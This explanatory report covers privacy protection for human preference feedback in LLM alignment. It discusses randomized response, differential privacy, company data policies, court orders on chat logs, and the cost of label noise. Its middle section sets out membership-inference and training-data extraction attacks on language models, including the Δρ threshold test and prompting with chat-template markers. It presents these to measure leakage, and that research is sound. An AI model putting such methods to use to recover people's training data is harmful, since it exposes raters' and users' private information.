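# Privacy-preserving collection of sensitive human feedback for model alignment

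## Sensitive feedback and the ways to protect it

Companies that develop chatbots train them partly on human feedback. People compare answers that a model has written, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Most of these comparisons are harmless to the person who makes them, but comparisons about abortion, sexuality, illness, religion or politics may not be, because a choice between two answers can reveal what someone believes or who they are. Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from many such choices while keeping each one private. Some add randomness to the choices or to the training, and others use cryptography to add up the choices without revealing any individual one.

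Suppose a company shows a rater, Dana, the question "Should abortion be legal after twelve weeks?" with two answers from its chatbot. Answer A gives most weight to the woman's right to decide, and answer B to the life of the fetus. Dana clicks on A. The company now has a preference label, a record of the prompt, the two answers and a single bit showing which answer she judged better. Dana may have chosen A because it was better written, but the bit is still a fair clue to her views. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, warn that preferences on politically charged prompts can expose a person's stance, beliefs or group membership, with risks including harassment and employment discrimination.

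If Dana thinks her employer can see her clicks, she may choose whichever answer seems safer, and the company will then train its model on an opinion she does not hold. Survey researchers use the term social desirability bias for people's tendency to give answers that others will view favourably.

### From a click to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to the labels. The reward model gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption, which Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, also adopt, is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

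P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so Dana's click raises A's score a little and lowers B's. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

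Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the chatbot on the labels themselves. For Dana's label, training tries to reduce this loss:

−log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Here π(A) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that controls the penalty for drift. Each update makes A more probable and B less so. Jiang and colleagues found that, at any point in training, the texts of the prompt and the two answers fix a single line along which the update can move the model. Dana's choice determines only the update's direction along that line and its size. At the start of training, the steps for "A is better" and "B is better" are equal and opposite.

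### Who could learn the choice

The company's own staff are the closest observers, because some of them have to store and check the labels. The company may also know who its raters are. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026), an article in the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen*, covers a French report in which European workers who train AI models said they often had to give their employer biometric data. According to the report, the companies also passed workers' sensitive information to other firms.

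Outside contractors do much of the reviewing. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it has acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Smith (2025) had described much the same at Meta in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's use of human reviewers, alleging that the company misled them about how private their conversations were.

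Hackers are a third worry. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists adversaries "ranging from organized criminal groups to state-sponsored intelligence services". The company wrote this article while contesting a court order, and the article describes a threat but mentions no breach.

The court order itself is better evidence of exposure. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI drew at random from the two years to November 2024. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand them over in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she said it had failed to show a risk to its users, given that the logs were de-identified and covered by a protective order. District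 Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A December 2026 ruling went further, because it concerned one known person. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the release of a school shooter's chats with most redactions removed. All of these orders dealt with conversations, but there is no obvious reason courts would give stored preference labels more protection.

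The last observer is a user of the finished model, who has no access to the company's files but can try to recover the training data by asking the model questions. Researchers have built attacks on language models that do this with some success.

### Differential privacy and randomized response

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a procedure. To see what it promises Dana, compare two datasets: D, in which her label is A, and D′, in which her label is B and everything else is the same. Let M be any procedure that turns the data into something an observer sees, such as a trained model or a single reported label. M is differentially private with strength ε (epsilon) if, for every set of outcomes S,

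Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. No outcome, then, is more than e^ε times as likely under one choice as under the other. A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise. Many training methods meet only a looser version of the guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side and so lets the bound fail with a small probability.

ε is easiest to read as a limit on how far an observer's odds can shift. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for preference labels, an observer's odds that Dana chose A can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever he sees and however he analyses it. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72. Someone who knows nothing about Dana and starts at even odds can end at 2.72 to 1, which is 73%. Someone who knows that she volunteers for an abortion-rights group, and so starts at 4 to 1, can go from 80% to 92%. The guarantee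 limits only how much her label adds to what the observer already knew.

Randomized response is the simplest procedure that meets the definition. S. L. Warner proposed it in 1965 for survey questions that people tend to evade. For a label with two possible values, the procedure keeps the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, it records Dana's click on A as A with probability 73% and as B with probability 27%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.72, as the definition requires. An observer who sees either label next to her name cannot be certain that she chose it.

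| ε | Observer's odds change by a factor of at most | Chance that the label stays true | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

A company could truthfully describe a system as differentially private at either ε = 0.1, where the reported label is close to a coin toss, or ε = 5, where it is almost always the true one. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute NIST, gives advice on judging such claims.

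Later processing cannot undo the protection. Jiang and colleagues show that the same bound holds for anything computed from the reported label, provided that the random draw stays secret. If Dana's browser kept a log of its coin tosses, anyone with the log and her reported label could work out her true label.

### Where the noise goes in

The definition doesn't specify who runs the procedure, which matters to Dana at least as much as the size of ε. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) treats the options as different assumptions about who may hold the raw data. In the central model, a trusted collector holds the true answers and adds noise only to what it computes or publishes. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, a template for describing such systems, states the assumption that the analyst may be malicious but the data curator is honest and runs the mechanism correctly.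 In the local model, Dana's own device adds noise to her answer before sending it, so the collector never holds the true answer. Both models have been used outside AI. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), the first deployment of differential privacy was the US Census Bureau's publication of commuting patterns, and the first widespread use of the local model was RAPPOR, a system for gathering usage data from Google's Chrome browser.

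In AI training, the standard tool for the central model of differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on the model update and adds random noise to the update. For the local model, it is randomized response. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines local label privacy this way, with a learner who receives only the randomized label. But a system can use randomized response without being local. The pipeline in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) collects raw survey responses, combines them into labels, and only then applies randomized response. This protects people from those who later see the labels or the model, but whoever runs the pipeline has already seen the true responses.

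The choice between the two models decides which observers the noise works against.

| Observer | Removing names | Noise in the central model | Noise in the local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's staff | Little help if the firm keeps account or payroll data | No | Yes |
| Contractor who handles the labels | Some help | No | Yes |
| Hacker who copies the database | Some help | No | Yes |
| Court | Some help, until a judge lifts the redactions | No | Yes |
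| User who probes the finished model | Little help | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" here always means "up to the limit that ε sets". A collector in the central model could delete the true labels after training, leaving nothing for a hacker or a court to take. But litigation can prevent deletion, as when OpenAI had to keep the chats in the Times case under a legal hold. Secure aggregation, which reveals a total without revealing any one contribution, and trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor, are intermediate options between the two models. They can hide individual labels from the collector, but they don't protect Dana from someone who probes the finished model unless the system also adds noise.

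### One label, one person, one conversation

Label privacy, as described so far, protects only a single preference label and treats the prompt and the two answers as known. A rater who works for a week may give hundreds of labels, and if many of them concern abortion, an observer can pool them. At ε = 1, about 73 of every hundred reported labels would match Dana's view, and anyone who counted them would have little doubt about what it was. User-level privacy protects everything that one person contributed. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule for extending the guarantee from labels to a person, which is that k labels, each protected at ε, give the person a guarantee of kε. A hundred labels at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which would allow an observer's odds to shift by a factor of about 22,000. A finer calculation, which accepts a one-in-100,000 chance that the bound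 fails, lowers the total to about 5.8. That is still weak protection, even though each label is nearly random at ε = 0.1.

Unlike randomized response, which can leave Dana's name on the record but makes her answer deniable, anonymity breaks the link between her and the record and leaves the record true. The remaining text may still identify her, however. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago and asks about switching from one named drug to another class. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description. Judge Wang gave weight to de-identification in the Times case, but Cho and Sun's argument implies that it deserves less.

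Label privacy protects a rater's preference but not the prompt or the answers. Jiang and colleagues assume that prompts and answers are public or machine-written, as in a well-known dataset where raters compared summaries of public Reddit posts, and they acknowledge that protecting the preference is insufficient when the prompt is sensitive. Teku and colleagues also say that only the labels are sensitive in most alignment settings. Cho and Sun, who are concerned with chatbot users, want to protect the whole record of prompt, answers and label. The two positions differ mostly because one concerns hired raters and the other concerns users. If Dana is a hired rater and the company wrote the abortion question, label privacy covers what she has to hide. If she typed "I am nine weeks pregnant and my husband must not find out" into her own chat, and the chatbot then asked which of two replies she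 preferred, flipping her recorded choice protects almost nothing. Cox's report describes a third case, in which contractors supply the labels but the sensitive information is the users'.

Feedback from private chats needs protection for the whole record, which randomized response on a single bit cannot provide. DP-SGD can protect the whole record, but it adds noise in every direction in which the model can change, whereas a flipped label affects only one.

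### What protection costs

The most obvious drawback is lower label quality. At ε = 1 more than a quarter of the labels are wrong, and Teku and colleagues note that such noise can degrade the trained model, especially when the dataset is small or ε is low. The developer knows the flip rate, unlike the rate of ordinary labelling mistakes, and can use it to correct the training loss or an estimated total. This correction, called debiasing, removes the bias that the flips introduce, but the developer still needs more labels to reach the same precision as with unflipped labels.

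The right comparison for the noisy labels, though, is with the labels people give without protection, which are not all honest. When Dana clicks on the safe answer because she fears her employer, that label is wrong too. Nobody knows how often this happens, and other people's cautious clicks will tend to err in the same direction. Random flips could do less harm than this bias if they made enough people candid. Finding out whether they do would require studying how people behave, because theorems about ε don't cover it.

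Randomized response also makes raters harder to audit. A company that pays for labels wants to know which raters click at random and which are trying to steer the model. It can check by comparing a rater's answers with other people's, or with the correct answers to questions that clearly have one. But with randomization, a single odd answer is not evidence against a rater. This is the protection Dana was promised, and it also covers careless and dishonest raters.

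The third drawback is reduced representativeness, which is how well the labels reflect the people the model will serve. Noise averages out over many labels, so it obscures the views of a small religious minority more than those of a large majority. Collecting labels without protection can also make them less representative, because the people with the most to lose from exposure have the most reason not to take part.

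## Evidence that feedback exposes people and that they hold back

The case for protecting feedback rests on the claims that feedback can expose the people who give it and that people distort their feedback because they fear exposure. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company can expose someone who suspects nothing, and people can fear exposure without cause. The evidence for exposure is far stronger, although most of it concerns conversations that companies store rather than what a finished model reveals.

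### Testing whether a model trained on a given pair

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has an example tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on it. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such an attack for preference data. It looks for the mark that DPO leaves on the probabilities of the two answers. The attacker measures how much each has changed and subtracts one change from the other:

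Δρ = π(A)/π₀(A) − π(B)/π₀(B)

π₀ is again the starting model, π is the finished one, and A is the answer the rater preferred. If training tripled the probability of A and halved that of B, Δρ is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a pair the developer never used, the ratios might be 1.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.3. The attacker picks a threshold and treats every pair above it as training data.

Feng and colleagues tested this attack on programming questions from Stack Exchange and film-review text from IMDB. The preferred answer on Stack Exchange was the one with more votes, and the preferred IMDB text was the more positive one. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement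 learning stage of RLHF.

| Data and model | AUROC after DPO | AUROC after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 |
| Stack Exchange, GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 |
| IMDB, Mistral-7B | 0.556 | 0.513 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | 0.771 | 0.549 |

DPO leaked more because it trains the chatbot directly on the answers in the pairs. Under PPO, the chatbot writes its own answers and a reward model scores them, so the labels influence the chatbot only through those scores. On Stack Exchange, the PPO version of Mistral-7B earned a higher average score than the DPO version, so PPO's privacy did not reduce quality as the reward model measures it. But Feng and colleagues attacked only the chatbot. The developer fits the reward model directly to the labels, so it might also leak to anyone who obtained it.

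The scores on IMDB may be low because Mistral-7B had little need to memorise individual pairs. It only had to learn to prefer the positive review, and it could tell preferred from rejected answers with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data. People's choices between two answers about abortion follow no such simple rule, so scores on them may be closer to those on Stack Exchange, but Feng and colleagues did not test contested opinions.

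An attack score also gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose an attacker sees one pair from the training data and one from outside it, both from the same source, and picks the training pair with probability p. If the two pairs were swapped and the model retrained, the same pick would be an error, and errors have probability 1 − p. Differential privacy limits how much the swap can change the probability of that pick, so p can be at most e^ε × (1 − p). For p = 0.93, ε must be at least 2.6, so no training procedure with a smaller ε could leak this much on average. A low score doesn't show that ε is small, however. PPO's 0.52 rules out only an ε below about 0.1, and a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

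The attacker also needs the probabilities that the finished model and a suitable reference model assign to the exact texts. Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its probabilities, and the reference model doesn't have to be a perfect match. When Feng and colleagues substituted a model of a different size from the same family, the scores on Stack Exchange were still 0.86 and 0.88. They say attacks on closed models, where outsiders have no access to the starting model, will need other methods.

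### Recovering examples the attacker has never seen

Extraction is a more ambitious attack because the attacker starts without the example. Chat models learn only in the later stages of training that special markers surround each message. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave a model little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a user's question and an answer. They repeated this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public, and searched that data for the closest match to each output.

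Character-by-character comparison found almost no copies. Barbero and colleagues then compared the texts by meaning and estimate that the stricter method had missed at least nine in ten copies. In one case, the model produced a maths question from the training data with the same correct answer but different wrong options. The two texts scored 0.70 on character matching, below the usual 0.9 threshold for a copy, but 0.99 on similarity of meaning. That output is as useful as the original to a competitor who wants training data, but similarity of meaning is a less suitable measure for privacy, because a version of someone's medical question with the age, drug and city changed might not identify anyone.

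OLMo 2 was trained on 939,000 question-and-answer examples and later on 378,000 preference pairs. Barbero and colleagues searched only the question-and-answer examples, so they did not test whether the method also reveals preferences.

Barbero and colleagues found that another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, could repeat questions from its PPO training word for word. So although PPO did well against membership inference, a model trained with it may hide which answer a rater preferred but still reveal the prompt, which is often the sensitive part of feedback from private chats. The prompts in this experiment were maths problems, though. OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled earlier training data or appeared in several versions, neither of which is true of a one-off personal message. The method also requires control over the markers, which companies with closed models do not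 give to users. Barbero and colleagues cite work suggesting that users might get round this restriction, but they tested only open models.

Recovering a training example does not by itself identify the person who labelled it, because a developer can train on a label without the rater's name. The data that Feng and colleagues used had no individual raters, because the preferences came from vote counts and the tone of the text. To learn one rater's opinion from a model, an attacker would have to know from another source that she had judged a particular pair, and then separate her influence from everyone else's. A model trained on the preferences of thousands of people who prefer answer A will favour A whether or not she took part. The exception is text that identifies its author, which comes mostly from users' chats.

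### What happens after a thumbs-down

The company's own records can expose people much more directly. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the most direct feedback ordinary users give, although it isn't quite a preference label because it rates a single answer. The three largest US chatbot providers all attach the surrounding conversation to it.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if a user gives feedback on it, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes storing the entire conversation as well. Anthropic normally excludes business customers' chats from training, but may train on them if the customer reports feedback. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes the widest collection of the three. If a user has turned off the Keep Activity setting,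 Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its models. But if the user gives feedback, Google receives the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, and may keep reviewed feedback for three years.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, with Keep Activity off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes with the feedback | Entire conversation | Entire conversation, with custom styles and preferences | Last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps |
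| May the company train on it? | Yes, even after an opt-out | Yes | Yes |
| How long the company keeps it | No period given | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Link to the account | No specific promise for feedback | Removed before use | Removed from reviewed feedback |

Under these rules, a click can move a private conversation from a protected category to an unprotected one. The policies describe what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how often they do it. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders can't see what data the companies remove before training or how they remove it.

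### Contractors and courts

According to reporting on OpenAI's contractors, reviewers don't see usernames but do see other clues to who the user is. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter, the model it uses to remove personal information, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. This weakness matters more than the filter's average accuracy because rare details are often the ones that single a person out.

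This evidence shows that people outside the company read sensitive conversations with some identifying context attached, but not that a contractor has recognised a user. Constantin cites a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people about recipients of their data when it collects the data, whether or not those recipients could identify anyone. The judgment may apply to OpenAI's contractors, but that is Constantin's own reading.

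Courts can make users' conversations public. A protective order covered the logs in the Times case, but on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's logs should be public from December 8. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she found no compelling reason for secrecy and rejected OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law. She allowed narrow redactions, mainly for advice on making weapons and some identifying information. The case is exceptional because the chats are evidence about a killing and the press had already reported many of them. Still, it shows that a company's objection may not be enough to keep a known person's conversations private.

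Deleting chats early can bring legal trouble. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats longer than usual where the law requires it or to resolve disputes. If a company keeps feedback for three or five years, litigants can seek it in any lawsuit filed in that time, although unlinking it from the account makes one person's records harder to find.

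### Whether people hold back

Dana could protect herself by skipping the abortion question, rating the two answers equally good if the form lets her, or choosing the one she disagrees with. There is little direct evidence that raters or chatbot users do any of these things because someone could identify them. There is also little direct evidence on whether being identifiable changes their ratings at all.

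The limited evidence on chatbot users suggests, if anything, that they don't hold back. People tell ChatGPT intimate things, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea that contractors read them. If so, many users can't be holding back to keep things from contractors, and their feedback may be candid because they are mistaken about who sees it. But this is one worker's guess, and reviewers can't see the questions that users decided not to ask, such as one about an abortion.

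Hired raters know they are working for someone, but they also follow instructions. According to internal documents that Cox saw, contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. A rater who follows such guidelines may choose an answer she dislikes even if she fears no one. Her label is then weaker evidence of her beliefs, and a difference between the two doesn't prove that she censored herself.

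The better reason to expect self-censorship comes from surveys on other subjects. Survey researchers have repeatedly found that people report more drug use and other stigmatised behaviour when they fill in a questionnaire alone than when an interviewer asks the questions. This suggests that some raters would also answer differently if their employer could not see their choices, but the size of the effect is much harder to infer. Raters may have less reason to hold back than people asked about their own drug use, because they are judging someone else's text and can always say they picked the better-written answer. But they may also have more reason, because an employer has more power over a rater than an interviewer has over a stranger. Survey researchers have separately studied whether protected questioning makes people more honest.

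Even modest caution could mislead a developer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, but one in five of them clicks on B to be safe. The recorded share for A is then 48%, so the majority seems to prefer B. If everyone instead answered honestly and randomized response at ε = 1 flipped some labels, the expected share for A would be about 55%, and debiasing would bring it back to 60%. The developer can't correct for caution this way because the rate of caution is unknown.

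The developer also can't work out that rate from the stored labels, because a 48% share could come from raters who honestly split 48 to 52. Attacks on the trained model wouldn't reveal it either, since even a perfect attack would recover only the label Dana gave, which may not be the one she believed in. A developer could find out by randomly assigning raters to work either under their own accounts or through a form that stores no identifiers, then comparing the two groups' choices on sensitive prompts. The experiment would also need some neutral prompts, because anonymity can make people careless. With one label per rater, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 people in each group.

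## Mathematical results on the cost of noise

A developer who uses randomized response chooses the flip rate, so they can calculate how much the noise will reduce accuracy before collecting any labels. For estimating what share of people hold a view, a few lines of algebra give the exact reduction. Training a reward model is harder to analyse. Mathematicians have to make assumptions about the model and the data, and their results describe how quickly the error falls as labels accumulate but don't give the number of labels needed.

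### Estimating a share from flipped answers

Suppose 1,000 raters judge the two abortion answers and 30% of them, including Dana, prefer answer A. At ε = 1, randomized response keeps each label with probability 73.1%. About 219 of the 300 labels for A stay the same, and about 188 of the 700 labels for B flip to A. The developer therefore sees about 408 labels for A, or 41%, and has to estimate the true 30% from that.

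Let s be the true share, p the probability that a label stays true, and q the share of recorded labels that favour A. On average,

q = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

Solving for s gives the debiased estimate:

estimate of s = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.408 − 0.269)/0.462, or 30%. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner derived the formula for a survey in which people spun a pointer that the interviewer could not see. The pointer landed on group A with probability p and on group B otherwise, and people said only whether it had landed on their own group. Warner noted that the same formula holds if people make a true statement with probability p and a false one otherwise, which is how label flipping works.

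The estimate is right on average, but dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies chance variation. At ε = 1, each extra recorded label for A adds about 2.2 people to the estimated number who prefer A. Warner showed that the variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = s(1 − s)/n + p(1 − p)/((2p − 1)² n)

The variance of the estimated share has two parts. The first comes from random sampling and is also present with direct questions. The second comes from randomly flipping answers and equals e^ε/((e^ε − 1)² n), where n is the number of respondents. For a true share of 30% at ε = 1, the two parts are 0.21/n and 0.92/n. Their sum is 5.4 times the first part, so the developer needs 5.4 times as many people to match the precision of direct, truthful answers.

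| ε | Standard error with 1,000 raters | People needed for each truthful direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6 points | 477 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 points | 20 |
| 1 | 3.4 points | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 1.03 |
| No flips | 1.4 points | 1 |

The multiplier at ε = 1 is lowest, at 4.7, when opinion splits evenly, and it rises as one side gets smaller.

A cleverer way of flipping answers would not avoid this loss of accuracy. Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016), in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, let the flip rate differ between the two answers and looked for the design with the smallest error. They proved that this design must use the full privacy allowance for at least one of the answers, and their variance formula implies that, for a given ε, flipping both answers at the same rate is best. *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities,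 and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013) proves more generally that, for estimating the shares of several categories, no procedure in the local model can have an error that shrinks at a faster rate than that of a minor variant of Warner's method.

The central model needs much less noise. One of n raters can change the true share by at most 1/n, so a trusted collector can publish it at strength ε after adding a single random error with a standard deviation of √2/(nε). With 1,000 raters and ε = 1, that is 0.14 percentage points, about a tenth of the sampling error. In the local model, noise is added to every label independently, so the noise in the average shrinks only as 1/√n.

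### When noisy answers beat dishonest ones

Those multipliers assume that people answer direct questions truthfully. Suppose instead that a third of the raters who prefer A click on B when the company can see their labels. The direct estimate then settles at 20%, however many raters take part. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, puts both methods on one scale:

direct questions: 0.10² + 0.16/n

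randomized response at ε = 1: 1.13/n

Randomized response and direct questions have equal error at about 97 raters. In any larger group, randomized response has the smaller error, provided everyone answers truthfully when it is used. With 1,000 raters, the root mean squared error is 3.4 points for randomized response and 10.1 for direct questions. With 10,000, the errors are 1.1 and 10.0 points, because extra raters reduce the variance but not the bias.

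Randomized response needs more raters to outperform direct questioning if the privacy protection is stronger or fewer raters hide their preference. It needs about 400 raters at ε = 0.5 and about 10,000 at ε = 0.1. If only a tenth of those who prefer A hide it, the direct estimate converges to 27%, and randomized response at ε = 1 needs about 1,040 raters to be more accurate.

The gain also shrinks if some people don't trust the protection and still click on B. The next table keeps ε at 1 and compares randomized response with the direct estimate of 20%.

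| People who prefer A but still click on B | Estimate settles at | Typical error with 1,000 raters | Raters needed to beat direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.4 points | 98 |
| One in six | 25% | 6.0 points | 127 |
| One in four | 22.5% | 8.2 points | 214 |
| One in three | 20% | 10.5 points | No number is enough |

In the last row, the flips do not make anyone answer more honestly, so the developer gets noisier data with no benefit.

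The estimate can be even less accurate if people carry out the randomization themselves, as with Warner's spinner, because they can ignore the result. If a third of those who prefer A always report B, the estimate converges to 14%, which is further from the truth than the direct estimate. Under the formula, even people who prefer B should produce a label for A 27% of the time, but those who always report B never do. Software that flips the label after the click prevents this, but raters then have to trust the software.

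Warner made similar comparisons for surveys of 1,000 people. In one, 60% of the population belongs to group A, and a tenth of group B claims to belong to A when asked directly. If 90% of the randomized answers stay true (ε = 2.2), the mean squared error of randomized response is about a fifth of the direct survey's. If only 60% stay true (ε = 0.4), it is 3.4 times the direct survey's. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* repeats the calculation for 2,000 people and finds a ratio of 1.8 in the 60% case.

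In another of Warner's cases, the population is evenly split and both groups lie equally often, so the lies cancel out. Direct questioning then gives an unbiased estimate of each group's share, and randomization only adds variance. So randomized response helps most when caution pushes people's answers in one direction, as it might when raters share an employer with known views. Warner called the method's advantages "potential" because they depend on how much cooperation it achieves, which can't be determined from the algebra.

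### Learning rewards from flipped labels

A reward model learns from labels on many different pairs of answers and must then score answers that nobody has judged. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) makes this problem manageable by assuming linear rewards. A fixed language model turns each answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, so training only has to find the weights. Cho and Sun note that this resembles the common practice of freezing a pretrained model and training a small final layer on top of it. The assumption fails if the developer retrains the whole network, or if no weighted sum of the features matches what people prefer.

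The theory also assumes coverage, meaning that the comparisons vary in every direction that matters for the weights. If the two answers in every pair were equally long, the labels could not show how much people value brevity. Chen and Tan (2024) prove in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that unlimited data cannot make up for missing coverage. Without coverage, two sets of weights can fit the labels equally well but recommend different answers, so any algorithm will fail on at least one of them.

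Chowdhury and colleagues correct for the flips in the training loss. Let P(A) be the probability that the reward model gives to a person preferring A. When the recorded label is A, their loss is

−p log P(A) + (1 − p) log P(B)

and when the recorded label is B, A and B swap places. Suppose Dana chose A. Her recorded label is A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and averaging the loss over the two cases gives

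−(2p − 1) log P(A)

This is the ordinary loss for her true label, multiplied by 2p − 1. Training therefore moves in the right direction on average, but at ε = 1 the average gradient is only 46% of its usual size, while the random variation from label to label is as large as before.

A more obvious approach is to choose the reward model weights that make the recorded labels, some of them flipped, most probable. Chowdhury and colleagues could bound the error of this approach only when ε is larger than the biggest possible gap between two rewards. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, discussed below, uses a different argument to bound the error for every ε, so the restriction seems to come from Chowdhury and colleagues' proof rather than the method.

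Their main result compares the two privacy models. Leaving out constants and the number of features, privacy adds the following to the error in the weights:

local model: 1/((e^ε − 1)√n)

central model: 1/(εn)

At ε = 1 with 10,000 labels, the extra error term is about 0.006 in the local model and 0.0001 in the central model. Halving the extra error takes four times as many labels in the local model and twice as many in the central model. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove lower bounds with the same dependence on n and ε, so no algorithm could improve these rates. In the central model, their algorithm's error is still above the lower bound by roughly a factor of d. In their simulations on artificial data with five features, the error was smallest for training without privacy and largest for the local model, as expected.

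Developers can't use these formulas alone to calculate how many labels they need, because the full bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible gap between rewards. This factor is about 10 if rewards differ by at most two points and about 400 if they can differ by six. It arises because each label reveals little about how much better an answer is when nearly everyone prefers it, and the bounds must hold even if many comparisons are like that. The bounds also assume that raters choose as the preference formula predicts, so raters who deliberately corrupt their labels need a separate analysis.

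### From rewards to the chatbot

An error in the weights matters only if it makes the chatbot's answers worse. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* measures that directly, using the standard RLHF objective: the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The suboptimality gap is the difference between the best achievable value of this objective and the value that the trained chatbot reaches. For local label privacy with ε up to 1, the gap is at most of order

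1/((e^ε − 1)² n)

A matching lower bound shows that, with enough data, no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The rewards don't have to be linear here, but the true reward must belong to the family of functions the developer is fitting.

The gap shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n because, near the best chatbot, the loss grows with the square of the error in the rewards, so a small error does little harm. Squaring the local term from Chowdhury and colleagues gives the same expression. Earlier work on locally private RLHF without the KL penalty found a gap that shrinks only as 1/√n, but it measured a different objective.

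The proof also yields a simple rule of thumb. Flipping reduces n labels to an effective sample of

n × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

so 10,000 labels are worth about 2,100 unflipped ones at ε = 1, about 600 at ε = 0.5 and only 25 at ε = 0.1. The cost at ε = 1 is again a factor of 4.7, the same as for estimating an evenly split share. Whether real chatbots follow the rule is a question for training experiments.

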